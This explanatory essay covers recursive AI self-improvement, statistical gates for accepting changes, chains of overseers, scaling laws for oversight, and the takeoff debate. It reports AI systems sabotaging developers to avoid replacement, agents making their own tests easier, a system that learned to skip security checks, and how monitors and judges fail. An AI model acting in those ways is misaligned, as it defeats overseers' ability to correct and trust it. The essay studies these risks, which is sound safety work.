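The first attempt is allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of accepting a change that isn't an improvement, the second about 0.83 per cent and the tenth about 0.045 per cent. The chance of ever making this mistake is at most 5 per cent, however many attempts follow. The guarantee holds only if every attempt has valid, fresh evidence and the agent cannot alter the gate. It covers only the score the developers chose in advance, and it doesn't limit how much damage a mistaken acceptance could do.

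Small steps make it easier to understand what a change does, but with this method they take many more comparisons to confirm. For one simple test that Wu and colleagues analyse, halving the gain quadruples the number of comparisons that is sure to be enough. At the first attempt, about 2,400 comparisons are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting a gain of ten percentage points, and about 236,000 are enough for a gain of one point. An agent that divides the ten-point gain into ten equal steps would need at least a thousand times as many comparisons in all. More efficient tests need fewer comparisons, but a small gain or loss is always harder to detect than a large one.

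The experiments show a similar trade-off. In a small numerical task, Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 chains that adopted whatever looked better in a quick trial, and 76.5 per cent of them accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. None of the chains with the statistical gate did so, though they used about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler gate that allowed a 5 per cent chance of error at each attempt did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. In simulated chains with a mixture of helpful and useless changes, the stricter gate made fewer mistakes than the simpler one, but it rejected so many good changes that its agents ended up performing worse. Nearly all the extra mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect.

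Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one attempt is capped, the expected number of changes the gate ever accepts is finite. As with the series of weaker formal systems, the agent starts with a limited amount of trust and uses it up. It can keep making changes beyond this limit by gathering stronger evidence for later attempts, which takes more resources as the chain gets longer.

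### Tests that stop working

All these gates depend on a test that stays reliable while the agent changes, and an agent that can edit its own tests may make them unreliable. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite both their policy and its tests, and finds that the scores they give themselves can stay high while the policy fails in use. The agent may have written easier tests, or the tests may share its mistaken assumptions. The paper's remedy is to compare old and new versions on a few fixed trials that the agent never sees. The agent learns only whether the change passed. If performance clearly declines, the system restores both the old policy and the old tests.

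A test can become unreliable even if nobody alters it, because its designers build it to catch the mistakes of agents they have seen, and a more capable agent makes different ones. *VeriFine* (2026), on AI systems that reason about physical situations, argues that the judge has to adapt as the agent improves, and that self-improvement stalls when the judge reaches its limit. A little human guidance can then recalibrate the judge. But if the developers change the test, they can no longer rely on the results of the old one. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes further, claiming that a system that rewrites its own verifier invalidates its whole history of improvements.

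Replacing a bad test may not repair the damage it caused. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a system that can modify both a coding agent and its own procedure for improving that agent. Researchers gave the system benchmark tasks in which websites used unverified security certificates. In response, it added a standing instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

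Developers can measure how good a gate, the check that approves or rejects proposed changes, is before they rely on it. If 95 of every 100 proposed changes are harmless, a gate that approves everything is right 95 per cent of the time but catches none of the harmful ones. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) therefore scores a gate by its agreement with a trusted reference, on a scale where approving everything earns 0 and perfect agreement earns 1. Under its rules, an agent may edit its own instructions, tools and skills unattended only if the gate is strong enough, and a person must approve any irreversible change regardless of the gate's strength. For a successor smarter than any available judge, though, there may be no reference that anyone has reason to trust.

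*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks the ways of checking an improvement, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of itself at the bottom. Systems with stronger checks had improved themselves more convincingly. Language models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback mostly failed to correct it and sometimes made it worse. Strong checks exist for much of programming and mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for whether an agent has kept its goals. This evidence suggests that self-improvement will be easiest to verify in the areas where verification matters least for safety.

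### Salib's case that an AI would hold back

Salib's central claim is that an agent has a reason not to create a successor it can't vouch for. Salib thinks AI systems would fear improved AI for the same reasons people do. Training the successor on the same objective as the original AI might not solve the problem, because the successor could come to value something different. Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips came to value bending metal, because that was how it made them. Its successor might find it more efficient to cast them in moulds and come to value casting. The original AI would regard this successor as a failure even though it made more paper clips.

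What an AI does depends, on this account, on the order in which it acquires three abilities. It must be able to improve itself, to recognise that an improved version might have different goals, and to align an improved version with itself. Salib considers all six orders and gives each an initial rating for the danger to humanity:

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
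| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because AI systems will probably solve easier problems first. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have others. To improve itself deliberately, it would need to understand all this and also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because an aligned successor is only one of the many capable successors it could build. People provide some evidence for this ranking, since most can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, few can advance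 the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

If alignment is the easier problem, some of the highly rated orders become more likely. But Salib points out that people would then probably solve alignment soon too. He concludes that progress may level off when AI systems reach roughly human ability, at least if the systems have any influence over it. That would give people time to work on alignment while AI systems are no better at it than people are.

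### Reasons it might go ahead anyway

The Darwin Gödel Machine, published a year after Salib's essay, fits this ranking poorly. It improves its own code, and nothing in the process requires it to consider whether its successor will share its goals. The language model inside could probably explain the danger if asked, just as Salib found that GPT-4 could. But an AI that can recognise a risk may still not think about it at the right moment, or care. Chen and colleagues mention Anthropic's report that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. Salib excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals, and these examples may be such systems. If so, his argument doesn't apply to much of the self-improvement already happening.

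An AI that recognises the risk might still take it. Suppose it expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal if it stays as it is. An improved version would have a 50 per cent chance of keeping the goal and achieving 10 units, and would otherwise achieve nothing. The gamble is worth 5 units on average, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept it. An AI whose developers are about to replace it has even less to lose. Salib's argument is strongest for an agent that is already doing well and expects a misaligned successor to be a disaster.

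Some improvements also carry little risk to the agent's goals, as Salib partly concedes for faster hardware. An agent can avoid Löb's obstacle if it only replaces its routines with faster ones that provably give the same results. Even an AI that refused to retrain itself could therefore become much more capable.

An agent's goal would be easier to preserve if the agent could read it and copy it exactly. A simple goal might also help. An agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi could test whether its successor still wants that more easily than an agent that wants people to flourish. But in Salib's example, an AI trained on the simple objective of making paper clips ends up valuing something else. Salib limits his point about goals scattered through billions of weights to current methods of machine learning. An AI built with an explicit utility function might have much less to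 fear from improving itself.

Developers may also improve the system whether or not it wants them to. Salib accepts that competition could push them to do this, and suggests that a few AI systems might cooperate to stop them by corrupting data, planting bugs and damaging hardware. That is not very reassuring, because an AI that sabotages its developers' research to avoid replacement is already doing what people fear from a misaligned AI. It would also resist a small, well-tested improvement as readily as a reckless one.

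Salib also treats alignment as a problem that an AI has either solved or not. But an AI might be able to vouch for a successor 1 per cent more capable than itself and not for one ten times as capable. It would then have good reason to refuse the large step but much less reason to refuse the small one.

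## Chains of small steps, each checked by the one before

An AI that can vouch only for a successor 1 per cent more capable than itself could still help to produce a far more capable one. Once it has approved the first successor, that successor can judge the next, and so on. After 232 steps, the newest version is ten times as capable as the first, although no version has had to judge one more than 1 per cent more capable than itself.

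### A chain that reaches back to people

*Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008), an early paper on controlling superhuman AI, proposed such a chain so that people could guide an AI vastly more intelligent than they are. The most capable AI is at the top, with gradually less capable ones below it, down to a first AI that people can understand. At each step, the new AI and the chain below it check whether the new AI deserves trust. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the proposal, *AGI Chaining*, each AI may improve its successor only as far as it can still understand the result.

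People and the top AI share the work on moral questions. The AI works out what would happen if it followed a particular moral system, and people decide whether they would accept that outcome. Armstrong thinks this suits both sides, because people are very bad at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging those consequences once they see them. For example, the AI might report that a rule to maximise happiness would end with everyone permanently drugged. People could then reject the rule, even if they had not foreseen the problem.

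The method is slow, and anyone who restarts it has to begin with an AI simple enough for people to understand. Armstrong also expects it to fall well short of the best possible future, since the chain learns only from the values people have now. He is aiming for a very good outcome that doesn't kill anyone. But people can judge an outcome only from a description of it. If the top AI leaves out something important, the AI just below it has to notice and explain the omission in terms the next one down can follow.

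### Training an agent with copies of itself

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a similar chain into the training of a single AI system. Their method, *iterated amplification*, puts the teacher slightly ahead of the student by using a person working with several copies of the student as the teacher.

Suppose someone wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. The person doesn't have to read it all. She can ask one copy about the power supply and another about the software, then combine their answers. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

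1. The person answers sample questions in this way, and the system records every sub-question she asks and how she combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate her decisions, so that she doesn't have to take part every time.
3. This imitator works with copies of the agent to answer many more questions.
4. The agent learns from those questions and answers to give the final answer directly, without splitting the question up.

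At first the agent answers at random, so the team does no better than the person alone. The agent learns to copy her simplest answers, and with its help on simple questions, she can answer slightly harder ones. The agent then learns to answer those directly, which makes the team better again. The team stays "modestly smarter" than the agent, which keeps learning to match it.

The person only has to split questions sensibly and combine the answers, so nobody has to recognise the right answer to the hardest question. But if the agent learns a mistake about simple questions, the mistake can spread to every harder answer that depends on them.

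Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The agent learned almost as quickly as when it was trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program took the person's place, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions. It isn't obvious, for instance, how anyone would split the question of whether a new mind is safe.

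An agent that gives good answers may also have acquired bad goals. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of the training in which the person and her copies of the agent also inspect the agent whenever it changes. The agent must pass this inspection, and the person and copies together are always slightly more capable than the agent.

### When it helps to divide a gap

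How far a chain can go depends on how much easier checking becomes as the steps get smaller. Let *q*(*g*) be the chance that a check across a capability gap *g* fails and lets a bad successor through. Suppose that checks fail independently and that one failure ruins the chain. If developers divide a total gap *G* into *n* equal steps, then:

chance of success = (1 − *q*(*G*/*n*))^*n*

Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks. If the risk of failure at each step is proportional to the size of the step, these effects almost cancel out. With a 2 per cent risk per unit and a total gap of 10 units, crossing the gap in one step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and crossing it in a thousand equal steps succeeds about 82 per cent of the time.

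If the risk of each step, *q*, is proportional to the square of the gap, *g*, halving the gap cuts that risk to a quarter. Covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the total risk roughly halves. Developers could then get as close to certain success as they liked by taking more, smaller steps. In general, this works only if *q* shrinks faster than *g*.

Real checks probably also have a minimum failure rate that has nothing to do with the gap, because a judge can misread a result or run the wrong test. Take an invented example in which *q*(*g*) = 0.01 + 0.01*g*² and the total gap is 10:

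| Steps | Size of each | Chance that a check fails | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 26% | 55% |
| 5 | 2 | 5% | 77% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.25% | 78% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 1.06% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.01% | 36% |

Ten steps are best, because beyond that a smaller gap hardly helps the judge, and every extra check adds at least a 1 per cent risk. Making the checks more reliable would help more than adding steps. If that minimum risk were 0.01 per cent, a chain of a hundred steps would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

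CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives a similar warning about combining an AI's decisions. If each of ten decisions has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and any failure ruins the whole, the combination fails 9.6 per cent of the time. Christiano calls reducing such failures *reliability amplification*. One way is to take a majority vote of three judges. If their errors are independent, voting cuts each step's failure rate from 2 per cent to about 0.12 per cent, and a ten-step chain then succeeds about 99 per cent of the time.

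The formula counts every failed check as final, so rollback would improve the odds too. If someone outside the chain caught half of the bad successors in time and restored the previous version, the original ten-step chain would succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

### A step that nobody can divide

Now suppose that 6 of the 10 units have no intermediate stages and must be crossed in one jump. The check across that jump fails 37 per cent of the time (0.01 + 0.01 × 36). If developers cross the other 4 units in one-unit steps, the whole chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time. Perfect checks on those four steps would raise this only to 63 per cent.

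*takes on takeoff*, an online note about how suddenly AI might advance, observes that using AI systems to supervise slightly smarter ones depends on capabilities not making a big jump. It adds that a smooth increase in computing power can suddenly change what a system does. Developers who divide the path into equal increases in computing power could therefore give their judges steps of very different sizes to check.

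A majority vote of three independent judges would reduce the failure rate at a jump only from 37 per cent to 31 per cent, because with judges this unreliable, two or more will often be wrong at once. A more capable judge would help more. If many copies of the judge, working as a team, could narrow the gap from 6 units to 4, the check would fail 17 per cent of the time. So developers who expected a jump would do better to strengthen the judge just before it than to refine the steps elsewhere.

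### Guards against stronger attackers

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how such chains would perform with real language models. (*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.) Up to 14 models played four games in which a guard tries to catch or contain an attacker:

| Game | What the guard must do | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
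|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the killer among a group of villagers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The gap is measured on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. Here it is a gap in general ability, based on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The estimates assume the best number of steps for each game. In Debate, a judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7 per cent is barely better than chance.

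Engels and colleagues also rated each model separately as a guard and as an attacker. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better guards but hardly better attackers. In Backdoor Code, capability helped attackers more than guards, but only because more capable attackers produced working sabotage more often; it was no harder to spot than the working sabotage of weaker attackers.

To model a chain, Engels and colleagues suppose that whenever a guard wins, the model it has just overseen becomes the next guard. The simplest case is one in which both skills rise point for point with general ability:

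chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))^*n*

Here *A* is the guard's advantage over an equally capable attacker. Suppose the total gap is 1,500 points and the advantage is 1,000. A chain of one step then succeeds 5 per cent of the time, two steps 65 per cent, nine steps 93 per cent and twenty steps 91 per cent. Adding steps eventually does harm because each step gives an attacker another chance to win, and even an equally capable attacker wins about 0.3 per cent of the time.

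When the guard's advantage is very large, the best step size is about 174 points, or roughly nine steps for a gap of 1,500. If the guard has no advantage, a single step is best, because each extra step adds a game that the guard will probably lose. In the real games, the best number of steps rose with the gap except in Backdoor Code, where two steps were best over a middle range of gaps and one step was best beyond it.

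These figures are forecasts, since Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. Their strongest and weakest models were 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 lies outside the data. In Backdoor Code, the strongest attackers won little more than half their games even against the weakest guards, and the 10 per cent estimate comes from extending the trend.

The forecasts may be too pessimistic for an ordinary chain, because every attacker had instructions to attack, while many real successors might be harmless. But catching an attacker doesn't make it trustworthy enough to judge the next model, and the calculation assumes that developers can repair it first.

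### Weak teachers and strong students

Each model in a chain might also have to train the next one, and researchers have tested this more directly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper, trained strong models from the GPT-4 family on answers from much weaker ones. The students usually outperformed their teachers, probably because they already knew a good deal about the task and the training drew it out. Burns and colleagues measured success like this:

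share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the student's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the student scores 70 and the best score is 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

They then tried a chain, with two models of intermediate size between the first teacher and the final student. The chain improved results on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students, but it helped only slightly with language tasks and not at all with predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. This fits the formula for dividing a gap. In chess, students recovered less of the gap when they were much larger than their teachers, so smaller steps could help. In the other two areas, a larger difference in size did not reduce how much of the gap students recovered.

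Crossing the whole gap at once also sometimes worked well with a better method. Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

A more recent experiment got more out of a chain by discarding the teacher's doubtful answers. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activity whether an answer was correct, and kept only the answers that the network rated most highly. Their first teacher had 0.6 billion weights and solved 6.9 per cent of the chess puzzles. The final student had 14 billion weights:

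| How the final student learned | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Directly from the first teacher, unfiltered | 38.1% |
| Through a chain, unfiltered | 39.1% |
| From the official solutions | 40.0% |
| Directly from the first teacher, filtered | 44.1% |
| Directly from a model with 8 billion weights, filtered | 46.1% |
| Through a chain, filtered | 48.2% |

The chain added 1 percentage point without the filter and about 4 with it, which suggests that chains work better when each teacher passes on fewer errors. The filtered students did better than the one that learned from the official solutions, mainly because the filter picked more useful puzzles. The teacher's move was also sometimes better than the official one.

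But the filter had to learn from puzzles with known solutions, and it worked less well on a different type of task. Developers have no comparable set of known answers for an agent's final goals. The experiment shows that a chain can pass on chess skill, but it doesn't test whether a chain would preserve a goal.

AI systems can also help improve these methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between a small teacher and a larger student. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026),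 there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production.

### Judges that share a flaw

The formula for dividing a gap assumes that checks fail independently. If they don't, the chain isn't necessarily less reliable. If each of ten checks has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, 82 per cent of chains succeed. If all ten checks fail together in the same 2 per cent of chains, 98 per cent succeed.

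The 2 per cent failure rate may be too low when a judge resembles the model it judges. Developers would probably estimate the rate by showing a judge faulty models from various sources and counting how many it missed. In a real chain, the successor might come from the judge or from similar training, and might share its blind spots. If this raised the failure rate from 2 to 5 per cent, a ten-step chain would succeed only 60 per cent of the time.

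There is some evidence of such a resemblance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Panickssery and others that a language model acting as a judge recognises its own outputs and scores them more favourably than those of other models. Burns and colleagues found that student models copied some of their teachers' errors. Larger students copied fewer, so the small steps that make a successor easier to judge may also make it more likely to inherit its judge's mistakes.

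A failed check can also go unnoticed. If a bad successor gets through at the fourth step, it becomes the judge at the fifth, and it has no reason to reject a successor that shares its goals. The remaining checks may all pass, so the developers will see ten approvals and can't count on a later judge to warn them that they need to go back.

Even if no check fails, small shifts in goals can add up along the chain, as in the Gandhi thought experiment, so someone still has to compare each successor with the original.

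Shared flaws also weaken voting. Suppose half of that 2 per cent failure rate comes from a blind spot all three judges share. Voting then leaves a failure rate of about 1 per cent, and the ten-step chain succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 99 per cent. Judges from separate companies, with different designs and training data, would probably share fewer flaws. But each judge would have to be nearly as capable as the system it judged, so several companies would have to build their chains at about the same pace and let their competitors' systems inspect their own.

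## Whether strong intelligence arrives in a jump

A chain of judges works only if somebody can build the minds in between. People who expect strong intelligence to arrive in a jump doubt this, but they can mean three quite different things:

- *There are no minds in between.* Every possible mind is either about as capable as people or far more capable, and nobody could build one that falls in the gap.
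- *There are, but they go by too quickly.* An AI passes through the intermediate stages in hours or days, before anyone can study them.
- *There are, but developers skip them.* A company could build the intermediate minds, but it goes straight to something much more capable because that is cheaper or because a rival is close behind.

Small steps would fail in principle only if there were no intermediate stages between weaker and much stronger intelligence. Even if an AI passes through those stages in a week, its developers can save a copy every hour and test the copies for years, provided they stop it in time.

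The usual definitions of *takeoff*, AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, measure how fast the world changes. AI Impacts, a research group, lists Bostrom's three kinds: slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, moderate takeoff months or years, and fast takeoff minutes to days. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even this slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. An AI could count as fast by either definition and still leave a copy that people could examine at every stage.

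### Chimpanzees and humans

The best-known argument for a jump comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky defends it in a written debate with Christiano about Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain technology that people have, but far less than 10 per cent of the effect on the world.

Natural selection works by adding genes, and it had time to add only a few after the human and chimpanzee lines separated. It favored people who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another. Yet people later used the same brains to master metallurgy and nuclear physics, which no ancestor had needed. Yudkowsky infers that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must have improved it in a huge number of fields at once. If such an addition exists for brains, AI developers might find a similar one.

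Yudkowsky sketches how a jump could happen. In his story, chimpanzees already have perception, some control over imagination, a store of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and adding reflection produces a human. An AI project that added the last missing part could then make the working mind a hundred times larger by buying a hundred times as many chips, which evolution couldn't do. Yudkowsky offers this as one of many possible stories and warns readers against treating it as the foundation of his view.

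The argument gives good reason to think that a small change in mechanism can bring a large change in capability, but much less reason to think that nothing lies in between. Evolution took about six million years, or roughly a quarter of a million generations, to get from the common ancestor to modern people, and each generation had working minds only slightly different from their parents'. Yudkowsky himself describes *Homo erectus* as a slightly worse human. The example does suggest that capability can stay almost level for a long time and then climb steeply, and developers could cover the steep part much faster than evolution did.

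### Feedback from self-improvement

Yudkowsky also expects a sudden change when AI systems begin to improve themselves. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases others that may split more. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each one causes. Applied to AI, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is below 1, a single improvement leads in the end to a limited total:

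total improvements = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

| *k* | Total improvements |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A small increase in *k*, from 0.999 to 1.001, therefore turns a process that dies out into one that doesn't. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the gap between them may be only a month, or even an hour.

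This calculation doesn't settle how long the interval would be. At a *k* of 1.001, the number of improvements per round takes 693 rounds to double. Those rounds take a tiny fraction of a second in a bomb, but would take almost two years for an AI that needs a day for each one. Growth is explosive only if the rounds are very short or *k* rises well above 1. Better AI might shorten the rounds by speeding up research, and might raise *k* by making each improvement lead to more further improvements.

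Whatever the speed, crossing the threshold changes where the process eventually leads. An AI with a *k* of 0.999 and one with a *k* of 1.001 could be almost identical when developers examine them. Developers could try to measure *k* while it is still 0.5 or 0.8, though counting how many improvements one improvement makes possible would be much harder than counting neutrons.

### Why a worse version usually comes first

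Christiano replies that when many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody will usually build a slightly worse version first if it is easier to build and nearly as valuable. So before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will probably be a slightly less intelligent one, and it will already have transformed the world.

He explains the human case by what evolution was selecting for. Chimpanzees are bad at technology because their ancestors weren't selected for it. Evolution gradually improves the traits it selects for, but other abilities can change very quickly as a side effect. AI developers, however, are trying to make their systems useful. If some component would make an AI far more general, they will want it as early as possible, even if it makes the system slower or more expensive, and will probably add it while the rest of the system is still weak.

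Even an all-or-nothing property can first appear in a weak form. Christiano thinks developers could already build an AI able to learn anything given enough time, but that it would be uselessly slow. Yudkowsky finds it quite plausible that the first general AI will be weaker than a person. He doubts that this would delay stronger AI by much, because its developers could give it a hundred times the computing power, and because it might write code or play Go from the start at a level early humans never approached.

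Yudkowsky mainly objects that an early version with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80 per cent as well as the finished aircraft. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it almost worked but produced no useful power.

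These examples count against Christiano's prediction that early versions will transform the economy. They count less against the strategy of small steps, which needs early versions that people can study, whether or not anyone would pay for them. When the reactor in Chicago was still unfinished, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team measured the neutrons as they added each layer, and used the measurements to predict which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. But Fermi knew from theory what to measure, and developers looking for the approach of general intelligence have no theory nearly as good.

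Neither side is certain. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, calls the arguments it covers speculative and reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff. It also points out that Christiano's gradual scenario is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

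### A different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that the smooth progress of language models may be a poor guide to how strong intelligence will arrive. He thinks language models will never reach it. Instead, he expects someone to discover a learning method like the brain's, which will go from obscurity to superintelligence in zero to two years.

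Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain, which he regards as one fairly uniform learning system made up of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it fit into a small genome. With this one design, unmodified, people have invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take at most about 30 more person-years of research. The forecast *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models will lead to superintelligence, estimates that the same progress will take millions of person-years.

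The new method would look unimpressive until late because a brain-like AI would have to work out its understanding from scratch. A language model becomes useful early because it gets most of its ability by imitating human writing. Byrnes compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more. In his view, anything that could stop a brain-like AI from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from becoming useful. He doesn't rule out that it could become both useful and superintelligent in the same week of a single training run.

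Feedback from self-improvement plays little part in this. Byrnes thinks that an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would get that ability from a general competence that also makes it excellent at everything else. He says the critical part is already over by then.

Critics have raised several objections:

- The first version of a new method will probably be inefficient. Companies would try it on their largest clusters, and get something useful but not superhuman, long before anyone could do the same on a single gaming chip.
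- A simple core can still take years to develop. A short guide could explain the essentials of a language model, but making one work well took a great deal of research.
- Developers could combine the new method with imitation, or with existing language models, which would make its early versions useful sooner.
- Evolution makes only small changes, and each usually has to be useful when it appears. If the brain depends on, say, twenty separate ideas, an AI with eight of them should already be worth something.

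Byrnes replies that imitation would get in the way. A person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and simply repeating it would not help her learn. He also argues that if progress is slow, some obstacle must let the AI become impressive and then hold it back for years. He can't think of one, and he challenges gradualists to name it. A possible answer is that each of the last twelve ideas on the list of twenty might take as long to find as any of the first eight.

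The argument from evolution has a weakness. The brain evolved in an order in which every stage worked, but researchers who copy the finished design may assemble it in a different order. Someone who copies a steam engine part by part, for example, may have nothing that runs until the last part is in. The researchers would then see a jump even though a gradual path exists. To follow the gradual path, they would have to know which parts they could leave out and still have a working mind, which takes more understanding than copying does.

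Even Byrnes doesn't claim there are no intermediate minds. He says developers could in principle slow a training run as much as they liked, down to the pace of one man doing the calculations on an abacus. In practice, he thinks only a group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could go slowly, and that it would gain months at best, because the method would need so little computing power that thousands of others could use it. His case against small steps is about haste and competition, and it depends on guesses about an AI that nobody has built.

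Competition could also lead developers to skip intermediate stages, even when those stages cost little. A company with a promising small system might go straight to one with a hundred times the computing power. If training costs are proportional to computing power, training versions with a tenth and a hundredth of the final amount would add 11 per cent to the cost. Training versions with a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on would roughly double it. Testing each version would also take time, and if a rival were a few months behind, the delay might matter more than the money.

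### How steady progress can look sudden

A task with many stages can make an ordinary improvement look like a jump. Suppose a task has 32 stages, an agent has to get through all of them in a row, and its chance of success is the same at every stage:

chance of finishing = (reliability per stage)³²

| Reliability per stage | Chance of finishing | Average stages completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
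| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

Raising reliability at each stage from 90 to 98 per cent takes the agent from almost never finishing to finishing about half the time. Someone who looked only at finished runs would think the agent had suddenly gained a new ability. Someone who counted completed stages would see the average rise from about 9 to 23, a large but much less mysterious improvement. The gain in reliability isn't trivial either, since the agent now fails a fifth as often at each stage.

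In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported results on a network exercise with 32 steps. As the table shows, if one model rarely completes such an exercise and the next often does, the second may simply be somewhat more reliable at every step. But the calculation can't establish that this happened, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model may be able to retry one that it fails. A single hard step could also stop every model until one finds the trick, in which case the result would reflect a real jump in one skill.

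Researchers had a similar dispute over language models in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks, some of them in arithmetic, at which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities *emergent* because they could not be predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so it works like a task with several stages. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

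Later work found that scoring was only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain quality and then began to rise, even with scoring that gave partial credit. Developers can sometimes anticipate such a threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models briefly on a task and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than before. This let them predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

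Economic figures can hide gradual progress too. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Here is an invented example in which the AI part grows tenfold every year and the rest, which starts at 100, grows by 3 per cent:

| Year | Output from AI | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 103 | 3% |
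| 2 | 1 | 107 | 4% |
| 3 | 10 | 119 | 11% |
| 4 | 100 | 213 | 78% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,116 | 425% |

The AI part grows at the same pace throughout, yet the economy grows almost normally for two years and more than fivefold in the fifth. This only just counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output doubles over the first four years before it first doubles within a single year, the fifth. Yudkowsky expects economic growth to give even less warning. In his main scenario, it stays at about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone, because regulation and slow adoption keep earlier systems from having much effect.

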